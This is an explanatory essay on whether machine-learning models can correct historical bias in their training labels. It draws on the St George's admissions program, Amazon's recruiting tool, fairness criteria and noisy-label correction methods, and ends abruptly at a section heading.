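# Can machine-learning systems correct the historical bias in their own training labels?

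## What training labels are and how past bias enters them

Training labels are the answers stored in a machine-learning system's training data. Label bias is a systematic gap between those answers and the ones an error-free, non-discriminatory process would have recorded, where the gap differs between groups of people. Employers, hospitals, lenders and benefit offices now screen people with systems that learn from records of earlier decisions. If the people who made those decisions discriminated, the systems learn from records that contain that discrimination. How far such a system is bound to repeat past decisions depends on what went wrong in the records, and quite different things can go wrong.

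Most of these systems use supervised learning. A developer collects past cases, each of which pairs facts about a person (the features) with a recorded answer (the label), such as "invited to interview" or "repaid the loan". A learning algorithm searches for a rule that turns features into labels with as few mismatches as possible. The developer applies that rule, called a model or classifier, to people whose answer nobody knows yet. The label usually stands in for a quality the developer cares about (the target), such as ability to do the job, but the algorithm works only with the label.

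### The admissions program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London ran into this problem decades ago. In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of about 2,500 applicants a year on the written form alone, and about 70 percent of the rest received an offer, so the initial screening largely determined who received one. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to mimic their decisions. He hoped to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

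Franglen tuned the program to match the selection panel's own gradings. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, reported that he modified the program until, by 1979, it gave a 90 to 95 percent correlation with those gradings. By 1982 it did all of the initial selection. In present-day terms, the panel's grading was the label, and the target was presumably fitness to study medicine. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes the school's old admission files as the program's training data. That term is a little loose, since Franglen adjusted the rules by hand, but the logic is the same because the program was judged by how closely it agreed with the panel.

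The application form had no question about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Low scores were better, and the program added penalty points regardless of academic record. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could add 15 points and that women received three extra points on average. Collier (2020), *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes how Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this in November 1986. He saw an administrator, William Evans, running applications through the program and asked him to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19, good enough for an interview. When Evans entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined.

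Evans had raised the matter internally in 1984, before Collier noticed it, and his line manager told him to keep it confidential. An internal review had also found the rules on name and birthplace, but Franglen assured the reviewers that these came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under the Race Relations Act. Its inquiry found the school guilty of discrimination by race and sex. Of the school's applicants each year, who numbered about 2,000 by Lowry and Macpherson's count, as many as 60 may have missed an interview solely because of their race or sex. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. The government's written answer in Hansard, the parliamentary record, confirms that the school accepted the allegations as proven (*St George's Medical School*,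 1988).

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the bias was the selectors' own and that the program had only copied it. The code did make the bias provable, because the Commission could point to the penalties in it. The makeup of the student body would not have proved it, since 12 percent of St George's students had non-European names, against 5 percent at the Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, attributes the higher share to clearing, the late round that fills remaining places once exam results are out. Clearing brought in 37 percent of the non-Caucasian entrants, against 11 percent of the Caucasian ones. These entrants had got the grades, which suggests the first sift was turning away people whom the school was glad to take on better evidence.

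The bias extended beyond one school. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get in after allowing for qualifications and some other predictors. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the name on the form.

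### Notation

A few symbols make it easier to say where a record goes wrong. The St George's case supplies an example of each.

- X stands for the features: exam grades and the other facts on the application form.
- A stands for the group a person belongs to, such as women or applicants of non-European origin.
- Y is the recorded label. Here it is the panel's verdict, with 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection.
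- Y* is the true label, the verdict that an error-free, non-discriminatory panel would have recorded. Usually nobody observes it.
- S shows whether an earlier decision let a later outcome be seen. The school can learn whether a student passes the final exams only if it admitted that student (S = 1).
- Ŷ is the model's prediction.

Notation varies between papers. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), for instance, uses Y for the unobserved fair label and Ỹ for the biased label that developers have.

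Suppose a model has enough data to be as accurate as its features allow. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that the rule with the fewest errors predicts 1 whenever more than half of the people with features x have a positive label, or P(Y = 1 | X = x) > 1/2. Suppose also that applicants from two groups have identical grades, and that 60 percent of them in each group deserve an interview. The panel judges group a correctly but turns down a quarter of the deserving applicants in group b. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, call this share the flip factor, written here as P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, A = b) = 0.25. Positive labels in group b drop to 45 percent. If the features reveal the group, as surname and birthplace did at St George's, the most accurate rule invites everyone with those grades from group a and nobody from group b,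 even though the panel invited 45 percent of those in group b. A model can therefore turn a partial bias in its labels into a total one even when the learning algorithm works correctly.

### Four different problems with a record

At St George's, the labels were the panel's own judgements, which were discriminatory. They did not record a separate event that the panel could have misreported. Interview decisions and performance ratings can carry bias in the same way, because the label is whatever the person in charge decided.

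Arrest records are biased in a different way. Whether a person committed an offence is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but arrests are an imperfect measure of it. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research from Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. They also cite work showing that speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after researchers adjusted for the amount of speeding. Detecting these gaps required data that didn't come from the police. The Seattle research used surveys and ethnographic observation, and the speeding research used mobile phone movements. Arrest is a proxy here, a measurable quantity used in place of the target, as medical spending is when it is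 used in place of medical need. Credit histories can have the same fault. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banks, which understates the record of immigrant communities whose members lent to each other informally.

A lender's repayment data can be accurate and still mislead, because it covers only the people who got a loan. This problem is usually called selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that wanted to improve its microlending with machine learning. If the model rejected someone the loan officers had approved, he could check whether that person had repaid or defaulted. If the model approved someone the officers had refused,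 he couldn't check, because there had been no loan. One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that the earlier decision-makers were right about the kinds of people they never approved. Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold, and anyone who makes them replaces a missing outcome with a past judgement, along with any bias in it.

A label can be correct even when past discrimination helped produce the outcome it records. In Adult, a widely used dataset drawn from the US census, about 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women have incomes above $50,000, according to Ceccon and colleagues. Assume that all the recorded incomes are correct. Discrimination in schooling, hiring and pay may well have helped produce the difference, yet Y = Y* for each person, because a careful and unprejudiced clerk would have recorded the same incomes. Changing a woman's label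 from "below $50,000" to "above" would make the record false. People object to the conditions the record describes, or to how someone uses it, rather than to an error in the label.

Mitchell and colleagues make the same distinction. They use "statistical bias" for a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, including both faulty measurement and unrepresentative samples, and "societal bias" for objectionable social structures that accurate data record. They argue that even a perfect measure of crime would be free only of statistical bias, since crime rates also reflect how a society defines crime. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) adds that one can describe an inequality without yet judging whether it is just, a judgment that requires a moral argument.

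People often run these problems together, I think mostly because the answer changes with the target.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook chapter, classes Amazon's hiring tool as a case of data that "faithfully records an unjust world". A hiring record can be a faithful account of whom a company hired, but when it is used to show who could do the job, it contains the judgement of whoever did the hiring, as in the St George's case. Income is likewise an accurate label for what people earn but a doubtful one for how good they are at their work. A single dataset can also have several problems. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, imagines a model that predicts reoffending from historical data with maximum accuracy. Better prediction would not fix the problems that judges may have released far fewer people from some groups, that police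 may have caught reoffenders at different rates, or that reoffending may not be a morally acceptable ground for the decision.

### Three fairness criteria

Researchers measure whether a model treats groups differently by comparing the groups' rates of positive predictions. The table shows an invented model that selects applicants for interview.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
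| Positive label (Y = 1) | 50 | 20 |
| Invited, among those with a positive label | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Negative label (Y = 0) | 50 | 80 |
| Invited, among those with a negative label | 10 (20%) | 8 (10%) |
| Invited in total | 50 (50%) | 24 (24%) |

Demographic parity requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The model does not meet this requirement, since it gives positive predictions to 50 percent of one group and 24 percent of the other.

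Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates only among people with a positive label: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). The model here meets this requirement because it invites 80 percent of them in each group.

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with a negative label. The model fails again because it invites 20 percent of these people in group a and 10 percent in group b. It would pass if it invited 16 of the 80 in group b instead of 8, but it would still fail demographic parity, since it would invite 50 percent of everyone in group a and 32 percent of everyone in group b.

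Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. A model that predicted every label correctly would invite 50 people from group a and 20 from group b. It would satisfy both of their criteria but break demographic parity, as any perfectly accurate model must when the groups' base rates (the shares with a positive label) differ. Demographic parity also permits careless selection. An employer could meet it by picking 50 people from group b at random, of whom on average 10 would have a positive label and 40 would not.

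They assume that Y is the true outcome. Suppose instead that the labels in the table came from a panel like the one at St George's, and that 30 of the 80 rejected people in group b deserved an interview. Group b then has 50 deserving applicants, as many as group a. The model invites at least 16 of them, and at most 24 if its other 8 invitations in group b all go to deserving people whom the panel rejected. That is 32 to 48 percent, compared with 80 percent in group a. The equal-opportunity test still gives 80 percent for both groups when computed from the recorded labels.

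## The argument that a model can only repeat past decisions

A biased model can pass a fairness test that relies on the same biased labels it was trained on. Many writers go further and conclude that a model trained on past decisions can only repeat them. The best-known versions of this argument date from 2016 onwards, and they differ despite sharing slogans.

### Who made the claim

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former data scientist, makes this argument in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016): "Big Data processes codify the past. They do not invent the future." In the lines that follow, quoted in Goodreads' *Weapons of Math Destruction Quotes*, she adds that inventing the future takes moral imagination, which only humans have, so people must explicitly build better values into their algorithms. In her view, then, a model can do better than its data if someone decides what "better" means.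 In an interview for Jacobin's *Welcome to the Black Box* (2016), she also said that algorithms "sanitize and obscure" historical practices and may make the old patterns worse.

Barocas and Selbst made a more limited claim in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), writing that data is often imperfect in ways that let algorithms "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers". Prejudiced labels are only one of five routes to unintended discrimination in their account, as Zuiderveen Borgesius summarizes it. The others are the choice of target, the sample, the choice of features, and harmless-looking features that reveal a person's group. In one of his examples, a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, that choice puts them at a disadvantage, even if the punctuality records are accurate and they outperform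 their colleagues in other ways.

Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the problem is prediction itself. "All prediction functions like a mirror," she writes, because it assumes that the future will repeat the past unless someone intervenes. She is writing about the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which in practice mostly predicts arrest. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate model will predict more arrests of Black people. In her view, a judge's hunch has the same fault but reflects the past less clearly.

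Mayson's claim covers accurate records as well as false ones. Police arrest Black Americans for marijuana far more often than white Americans, although the two groups use it at about equal rates, so those arrests misrepresent who broke the law. For other crimes, the rates of offending may differ. In that case there is no false label to correct, just as there was none in the census incomes. Mayson would instead change the response to a high score, offering support rather than detention.

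The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the mirror metaphor to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), as quoted in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, describes AI's algorithms as "mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the unsustainable patterns of the past". In an interview with *New Humanist* (2024), she said that AI mirrors "don't reason or understand at all". As evidence, she cited language models' answers to a question about how to take a goat across a river in a boat. The models proposed a series of pointless trips because they were following the pattern of a harder puzzle that also involves a wolf and a cabbage. This evidence applies only to the models of 2024, and the test would have to be repeated on each new generation.

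### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out every step. Put together, their claims come to roughly this:

1. The labels are past decisions.
2. Training rewards agreement with the labels.
3. Agreement with the labels includes agreement with their bias.
4. Nothing in the data marks which labels are unjust.
5. The model has no other knowledge to judge them by.

So the model cannot correct them.

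If any premise is false, the argument fails, but that doesn't mean a model can correct its labels. For example, premise 1 is false for a lender that trains its model on repayments instead of loan officers' decisions, but the repayment data may still be misleading.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) treats the slogan as folk wisdom that needs testing, and it shows how much the argument depends on premise 1. In its mathematical model, police search a white pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband is at least c, and a Black pedestrian if it is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officers' bias. Rambachan and Roth prove that if a developer trains an algorithm to predict whom the police searched, the predicted search rate for Black pedestrians rises or stays the same as τ grows. Vallor's mathematical guarantee therefore more or less exists for this label. It also holds if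 the developer records everyone whom the police didn't search as carrying nothing. It does not extend to a model trained only on what the searches found, so research on learning from outcomes is relevant to premise 1, as is research on choosing a different target.

Premise 2 describes ordinary training, but developers can change the training objective. Fairness constraints add a second requirement, and reweighting penalizes disagreement with some labels more than with others. Tests of both methods are relevant to this premise.

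Premise 3 depends on how well the features reveal a person's group. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured this with 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth. Then they added an artificial bias, raising men's scores by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. After training models on the altered scores, they rewrote each application to read as a man's or a woman's and compared the predictions. With an idealized model, the gap between the two versions should be

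gap = (gap when trained on the true scores) + 2b × d,

where d is how far the rewriting shifts the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the features gave no hint of gender, d would be 0 and the model would inherit none of the added bias. Isley and colleagues left gender out of the features, yet d came to 0.91, because the text of the applications gave it away. The formula implies that a model would reproduce 91 percent of the added bias, and the measured gaps broadly followed it. Experiments that restrict a model's inputs bear on premise 3, and so do attempts to change the labels before training.

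Mayson comes close to stating premise 4. Police records can't show how far arrest rates differ from offending rates, because most crimes never lead to an arrest. In 2017, US police cleared 45.6 percent of reported violent offenses and 17.6 percent of reported property offenses by arrest. She argues that without the true rates, anyone who adjusts the data is only making it fit the picture they prefer. The relevant evidence is mathematical work on what can be learned from biased labels alone, along with audit studies, in which researchers send out matched applications to measure discrimination directly.

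Premise 5 is plausible for a model that has only a table of applicants and verdicts to learn from. But a language model has already processed a great deal of writing about discrimination before it receives the table. Researchers can test whether it can use that writing to judge a label.

### Does a model parrot its labels?

A model fitted to past decisions learns something closer to their average than to the individual decisions. People who accept the argument often say that the model "parrots" those decisions, but a parrot repeats particular utterances, mistakes included. If training penalizes the squared difference between prediction and label, the best single prediction for a set of identical applicants is the mean of their scores. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for features x approaches E[Y | X = x], the average label among people with those features.

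Suppose ten recruiters score applications out of 100. Each sees one applicant from group a and one from group b, and all 20 applicants have the same features and deserve a 70. The recruiters make independent errors, some too high and some too low. All ten also take 8 points off anyone in group b.

| Recruiter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
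| Group a | 79 | 66 | 82 | 63 | 59 | 73 | 76 | 61 | 68 | 75 | 70.2 |
| Group b | 56 | 70 | 59 | 72 | 64 | 50 | 69 | 57 | 66 | 54 | 61.7 |

A model that can tell the groups apart will predict 70.2 for group a and 61.7 for group b. Before the penalty, individual scores were off by as much as 12 points, but these slips nearly cancel out in the averages, while the penalty remains. If the slips have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error they cause in an average of n scores is 10/√n, which is 3.2 points for ten scores and 0.3 for a thousand. The penalty stays at 8 points however many scores the employer collects.

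The model can therefore be more accurate than the recruiters for both groups without being any fairer between them. Measured against the deserved score, a recruiter's average squared error is 10² = 100 for group a and 8² + 10² = 164 for group b. A model fitted to a thousand scores from each group reduces these to 0.1 for group a and 64.1 for group b, where almost all the remaining error comes from the penalty.

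Some people in group b had also been getting through because of the slips. If the slips follow a bell curve and the employer interviews everyone who scores 65 or more, the recruiters pass about 69 percent of these applicants in group a and 38 percent in group b. The model passes all of those in group a and none of those in group b.

A model trained on yes-or-no verdicts can correct a prejudice that only a minority of recruiters hold. Suppose seven out of ten recruiters invite every applicant with a given set of features, while the other three refuse everyone in group b. Applicants in group b with those features are then invited 70 percent of the time, so the rule with the fewest mismatches invites all of them. The model has removed the effect of the three recruiters' prejudice using only the labels. If the labels were numerical scores, the model would only reduce that effect. For example,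 if three of the ten recruiters took off 20 points, the model would take off 6. Premise 3 is therefore too strong in general, but it holds for a penalty that most of the decision-makers share.

### Models that outperform the judges they copy

Psychologists found decades ago that a model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which simple formulas predicted results, such as faculty ratings of new PhDs, better than skilled people did by intuition. Those formulas were fitted to known results, and Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula fitted only to a person's judgments could also predict better than that person.

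Lewis Goldberg reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had used patients' answers to a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, to judge whether they were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist he built a linear model, a weighted sum of the questionnaire scores that approximated that psychologist's judgments as closely as possible. The models generally matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists they copied did.

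The explanation is much the same as for the recruiters. The formula applies a psychologist's usual weights every time, without the lapses. It also drops anything else the psychologist was doing. Goldberg found that some of this was insight, because the part of the judgments that his linear models missed still had some relation to the true condition. On balance, removing the lapses improved accuracy more than losing the insight reduced it.

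In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes (1979) collected similar results from other tasks, including predictions of students' grades. He also tried formulas whose weights were random except that each had the right sign. These did about as well as the models of the judges, so much of the gain seems to come from applying any sensible formula consistently rather than from distilling an expert's wisdom.

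*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared algorithms with judges making bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail, and must by law consider the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers trained their main algorithm on whether released defendants had failed to appear, and a second one to predict the judges' own release decisions. This "predicted judge" outperformed the real judges. The researchers concluded that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps mood or how a defendant looked, added more noise than information.

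So the claim that a model can only repeat past decisions is wrong if it means that a model can't be better than the people it copies. But if every judge in a city set a stricter standard for one group, a model trained to predict their decisions would apply it too, and more consistently. These studies could also check the models against information that the people being modeled had not produced, such as diagnoses, grades or court attendance. Without the diagnoses, Goldberg could have measured only how closely each model matched its psychologist, and no model can score higher than the psychologist on that measure.

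### Amazon's recruiting tool

The usual example of a model that repeats past bias is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Stanford Social Innovation Review uses it to illustrate Vallor's mirror. Nearly everything known about the tool comes from Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

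In 2014, a team at Amazon began work on software to search the web for promising job candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realized that its system's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but that did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates by gender in other ways.

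Amazon had disbanded the team behind the tool by the start of 2017. Later accounts often say that it scrapped the tool because of this bias in 2018, which is the year of the Reuters report. Dastin's sources also described a more basic failure, saying that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

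Dastin does not report whether the models learned to predict whom Amazon had hired, whom it had interviewed, or something else, so nobody outside the company can say why the word "women's" lowered a score. The shortage of women among past applicants is not enough to explain it. If Amazon had hired women and men with similar résumés at the same rate, the word would not have helped a model predict hiring, and its weight should have been close to zero.

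Recruiters may have turned women down unfairly, as people usually assume. Or the team may have trained the models to look for résumés like those of its existing engineers. A word that few of those engineers used could then count against a candidate even if no recruiter had been unfair. Chance could also have contributed, given so many terms and such erratic results, but chance alone would not tend to push the word, the colleges and the verbs in the same direction.

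Isley and colleagues propose another explanation, that the data left out features relevant to the job. They show that for a linear model the gap between the male and female versions of an application is

gap = sᵀα,

where s lists how much each feature changes when someone rewrites the application, and α lists the weight the model gives each feature. Nothing in the formula requires biased labels. Suppose, as an invented case, that Amazon's recruiters rightly valued long experience, that the 50,000 terms captured it poorly, and that the women who applied were on average younger. "Women's" would then pick up a negative weight as a sign of short experience, and a woman with 20 years in the field would lose points for it.

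Something like this happened in their own admissions data, with the sexes reversed. A model trained on the unaltered scores rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version, give or take 0.56. The gap almost disappeared in models with a wider set of features, including better information about students' past performance. The authors had no data from Amazon, so their explanation is only a possibility there. Dastin's report that the models gave little weight to skills common across applicants, such as the ability to write various kinds of code, fits it fairly well. But a model that misses most of what matters for a job could also copy unfair rejections.

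The two explanations require different fixes. If recruiters had rejected women unfairly, Amazon would have needed better labels, and adding more facts about each candidate might have left the penalty in place. If the decisions were sound and the résumé terms missed something important, the labels needed no correction, and the models needed the missing facts. Amazon declined to comment to Reuters on the technology's problems.

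## Why biased labels do not reveal their own bias

Even someone with all of Amazon's résumés and labels might not have been able to distinguish between the two explanations of its tool, because unfair rejections and a missing fact about the applicants can produce the same records. This is premise 4 of the argument, that nothing in the data marks which labels are unjust. A small invented example proves it for one simple kind of bias.

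### Two worlds with the same records

An employer's panel screened 300 applicants from each of two groups, a and b. In each group, 100 people had low grades, 100 middling grades and 100 high grades. The panel invited 50 percent of group a and 30 percent of group b. Suppose it was right about everyone in group a, and consider two accounts of what happened in group b.

In World 1, half of group b deserved an interview, the same share as in group a. The panel turned away 40 percent of the deserving applicants in group b, whatever their grades, and made no other mistakes. In World 2, only 30 percent of group b deserved an interview, and the panel made no mistakes. For instance, the job might require a driving license, which everyone in group a has but only 60 percent of group b has, and the records might not include licenses.

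| | Applicants | Invited | Deserving in World 1 | Deserving in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, low grades | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Group a, middling grades | 100 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Group a, high grades | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Group b, low grades | 100 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Group b, middling grades | 100 | 33 | 55 | 33 |
| Group b, high grades | 100 | 45 | 75 | 45 |

The developer can see how many people applied and how many the panel invited, but not how many deserved it. Since the panel invited nobody undeserving in either world, the recorded rate at each grade level is

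P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = b) = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, A = b) × P(Y* = 1 | X = x, A = b).

For high grades this gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 in World 1 and 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 in World 2. The results for the other grade levels also match, and the numbers of applicants are the same. The joint distribution of features, group and recorded label is therefore identical in the two worlds.

A learning algorithm receives only a sample from that distribution, so it cannot produce different models for World 1 and World 2. No single model is best in both. In World 1, inviting everyone in group b with middling or high grades is the most accurate rule for that group and makes 90 mistakes among the 300 applicants, but the same rule makes 134 in World 2. Refusing everyone in group b makes 90 mistakes in World 2 and 150 in World 1. A million more applicants would only make the estimates of the 12, 33 and 45 percent rates more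 precise. Testing the model on records held back from training would not help either, because the same panel produced them.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, similarly argues that many combinations of candidate quality and recruiter bias could have produced a given training dataset in recruitment, just as unequal hiring rates alone do not prove discrimination.

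In both worlds, applicants from group b with high grades deserve an interview more often than those with low grades, so a model can still use the records to rank people within the group correctly. But it cannot learn from them where the cut-off for the group should be.

### What the records can rule out

Data can rule out a particular account of the bias. World 1 would be impossible if the panel had invited 70 percent of group b applicants with high grades, because a panel that turns away 40 percent of deserving applicants can't invite more than 60 percent of any set of applicants.

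*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives a general test of this kind. It assumes that the groups have the same true base rate, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. One of its invented datasets lists 63 men and 37 women by degree. Every man with a PhD has a positive label, and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. Random errors would have left exceptions, so the men's labels must be right, and their true rate is 71 percent. Two-thirds of the women with PhDs have a positive label, so at most a third of the deserving women can have been wrongly labelled negative. Correcting those errors would raise the women's rate from 27 percent to at most 41 percent. That is still below the men's rate, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

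Applied to the panel's records, the same test allows a wide range of true rates. Even if the true rates in groups a and b are equal, the panel may have made mistakes in both groups and in both directions, while still being more likely to invite deserving applicants than others. The common rate could then be anywhere from 37.5 percent, if nobody with low grades deserved an interview, to about 67 percent, if everyone with high grades did. To arrive at World 1, one must therefore assume not only that the rates are equal but also that the panel judged group a correctly and never invited an undeserving applicant from group b.

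The test also fails if the chance of a wrong label can vary with a person's features. For example, if the assessors in the invented dataset were especially harsh on women with bachelor's degrees, the women's true rate could equal the men's. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) states the general result that nobody can identify error rates of this kind from the recorded labels without further assumptions.

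### Two worldviews

Developers who want to correct the labels must bring in an outside assumption. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes the two most common ones. It distinguishes a construct space, which holds the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, from an observed space, which holds the available measurements. For example, a college might care about applicants' grit but have only their scores on a grit questionnaire.

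The worldview they call "what you see is what you get" assumes that the two spaces are essentially the same, so that people who differ by a certain amount in their real qualities differ by about as much in the measurements. "We're all equal" assumes that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities. Any large gap between groups in the measurements must then come from the measuring. World 2 fits the first worldview and World 1 fits the second. (Favier and colleagues use the name "we're all equal" for a different condition, that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive true label whatever their group.)

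Both worldviews can also be wrong at once. If 40 percent of group b deserved an interview and the panel turned away a quarter of them, the records would again show 30 percent. Part of the gap would be real, and the panel would have caused the rest. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) therefore treats the choice between the worldviews as a matter of degree.

Brown and Dai note in *Label Bias, Label Shift* that most work on label bias, including the studies whose repairs do well, assumes equal true base rates across groups. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that a fairness constraint can recover the best rule in a world much like World 1, but they concede that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it for offenses that groups commit at similar rates but that lead to very different arrest rates. That defense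 is good where it applies because it rests on evidence from outside the arrest records, but such evidence is uncommon. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which deals with fairness in working systems, papers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

### Accurate labels from an unjust world

Once an employer has decided what makes someone deserve an interview, it is a matter of fact whether the panel turned away 40 percent of the deserving applicants in group b. This may be hard to establish, but evidence could settle it. For example, a second panel could reassess a sample of the applicants more thoroughly.

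What makes someone deserving is partly a moral question. Friedler and colleagues describe several policies that a college might adopt. It could admit people for what they have achieved by the time they apply, or for the potential they were born with, regardless of how their upbringing affected it. In both cases the college could ask whether the groups are in fact equal in the quality it chose. It could also treat admission as a social equalizer and admit applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. Equality is then part of the policy, so no measurement could show it to be mistaken.

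Friedler and colleagues therefore allow a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading the groups do differ, but the decision should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. But if the second panel confirmed the first panel's verdicts on group b, that would count against a belief that the groups are equal, not against a decision to treat them as equal.

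Suppose the panel was right, and fewer people in group b were ready for the job because the city had neglected their schools. The labels would then be accurate, even though they reflect an injustice. The records would look the same as in the case with the driving licenses, and no label needs correcting in either case. An employer who invites equal shares of both groups would be making up for the neglected schools, but would also interview more people who are not ready for the job.

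Whether the employer should do so depends on the decision. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who argued that society should level the playing field up to some point in people's lives and hold them responsible for their choices and effort after that. A college that has years to teach its students could reasonably take part in the leveling. A hospital appointing surgeons has much less room to do that, because its patients would bear the consequences.

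### If someone knows the error rates

The problem in the two-worlds example disappears if the developer knows how often the panel got group b wrong. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to use that knowledge. Write ρ₊ for the share of deserving people whom the panel recorded as negative, and ρ₋ for the share of undeserving people whom it recorded as positive. The best rule for the true labels then predicts 1 whenever the recorded rate is above

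(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋) / 2.

In World 1, ρ₊ is 0.4 and ρ₋ is 0 for group b, so the cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The model invites applicants with middling grades (33 percent) and high grades (45 percent), which is correct in that world. In World 2, both error rates are 0, the cut-off stays at 0.5, and the model invites nobody from group b.

Their other method leaves the cut-off alone and changes the loss, the penalty that training assigns to each mismatch. If ℓ(t, y) is the penalty for predicting t when the label is y, each recorded positive in World 1's group b receives the penalty

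(ℓ(t, 1) − 0.4 × ℓ(t, 0)) / 0.6,

while recorded negatives keep the ordinary one. Of every 100 deserving applicants, the panel recorded 60 as positive and 40 as negative. Under the new penalty, each of the 60 counts as 1.67 positives and cancels 0.67 of a negative. Together they count as 100 positives and cancel 40 negatives, which is what correct labels would have given. On an artificial dataset, the methods reached more than 88 percent accuracy even after the researchers had corrupted 40 percent of the labels.

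Natarajan and colleagues suggest finding the error rates in practice by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out cases. That won't work if the same panel judged the held-out cases. A cut-off of 0.5 for group b matches more of the panel's verdicts than a cut-off of 0.3, so cross-validation on those verdicts would favor the assumption that the panel was unbiased, even in World 1.

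The developer also needs separate error rates for each group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) describes an experiment that flipped 30 percent of women's labels in the Adult census data, in both directions, and left men's labels unchanged. Requiring the model to treat the sexes equally, as measured by these labels, could make it less accurate for men. The recorded labels can't provide evidence about rates of unfair rejection, though an audit study can provide some. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) observes that earlier methods either took the error rates as given or estimated them using clean labels, repeated labels or extra assumptions.

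### If some true labels are certain

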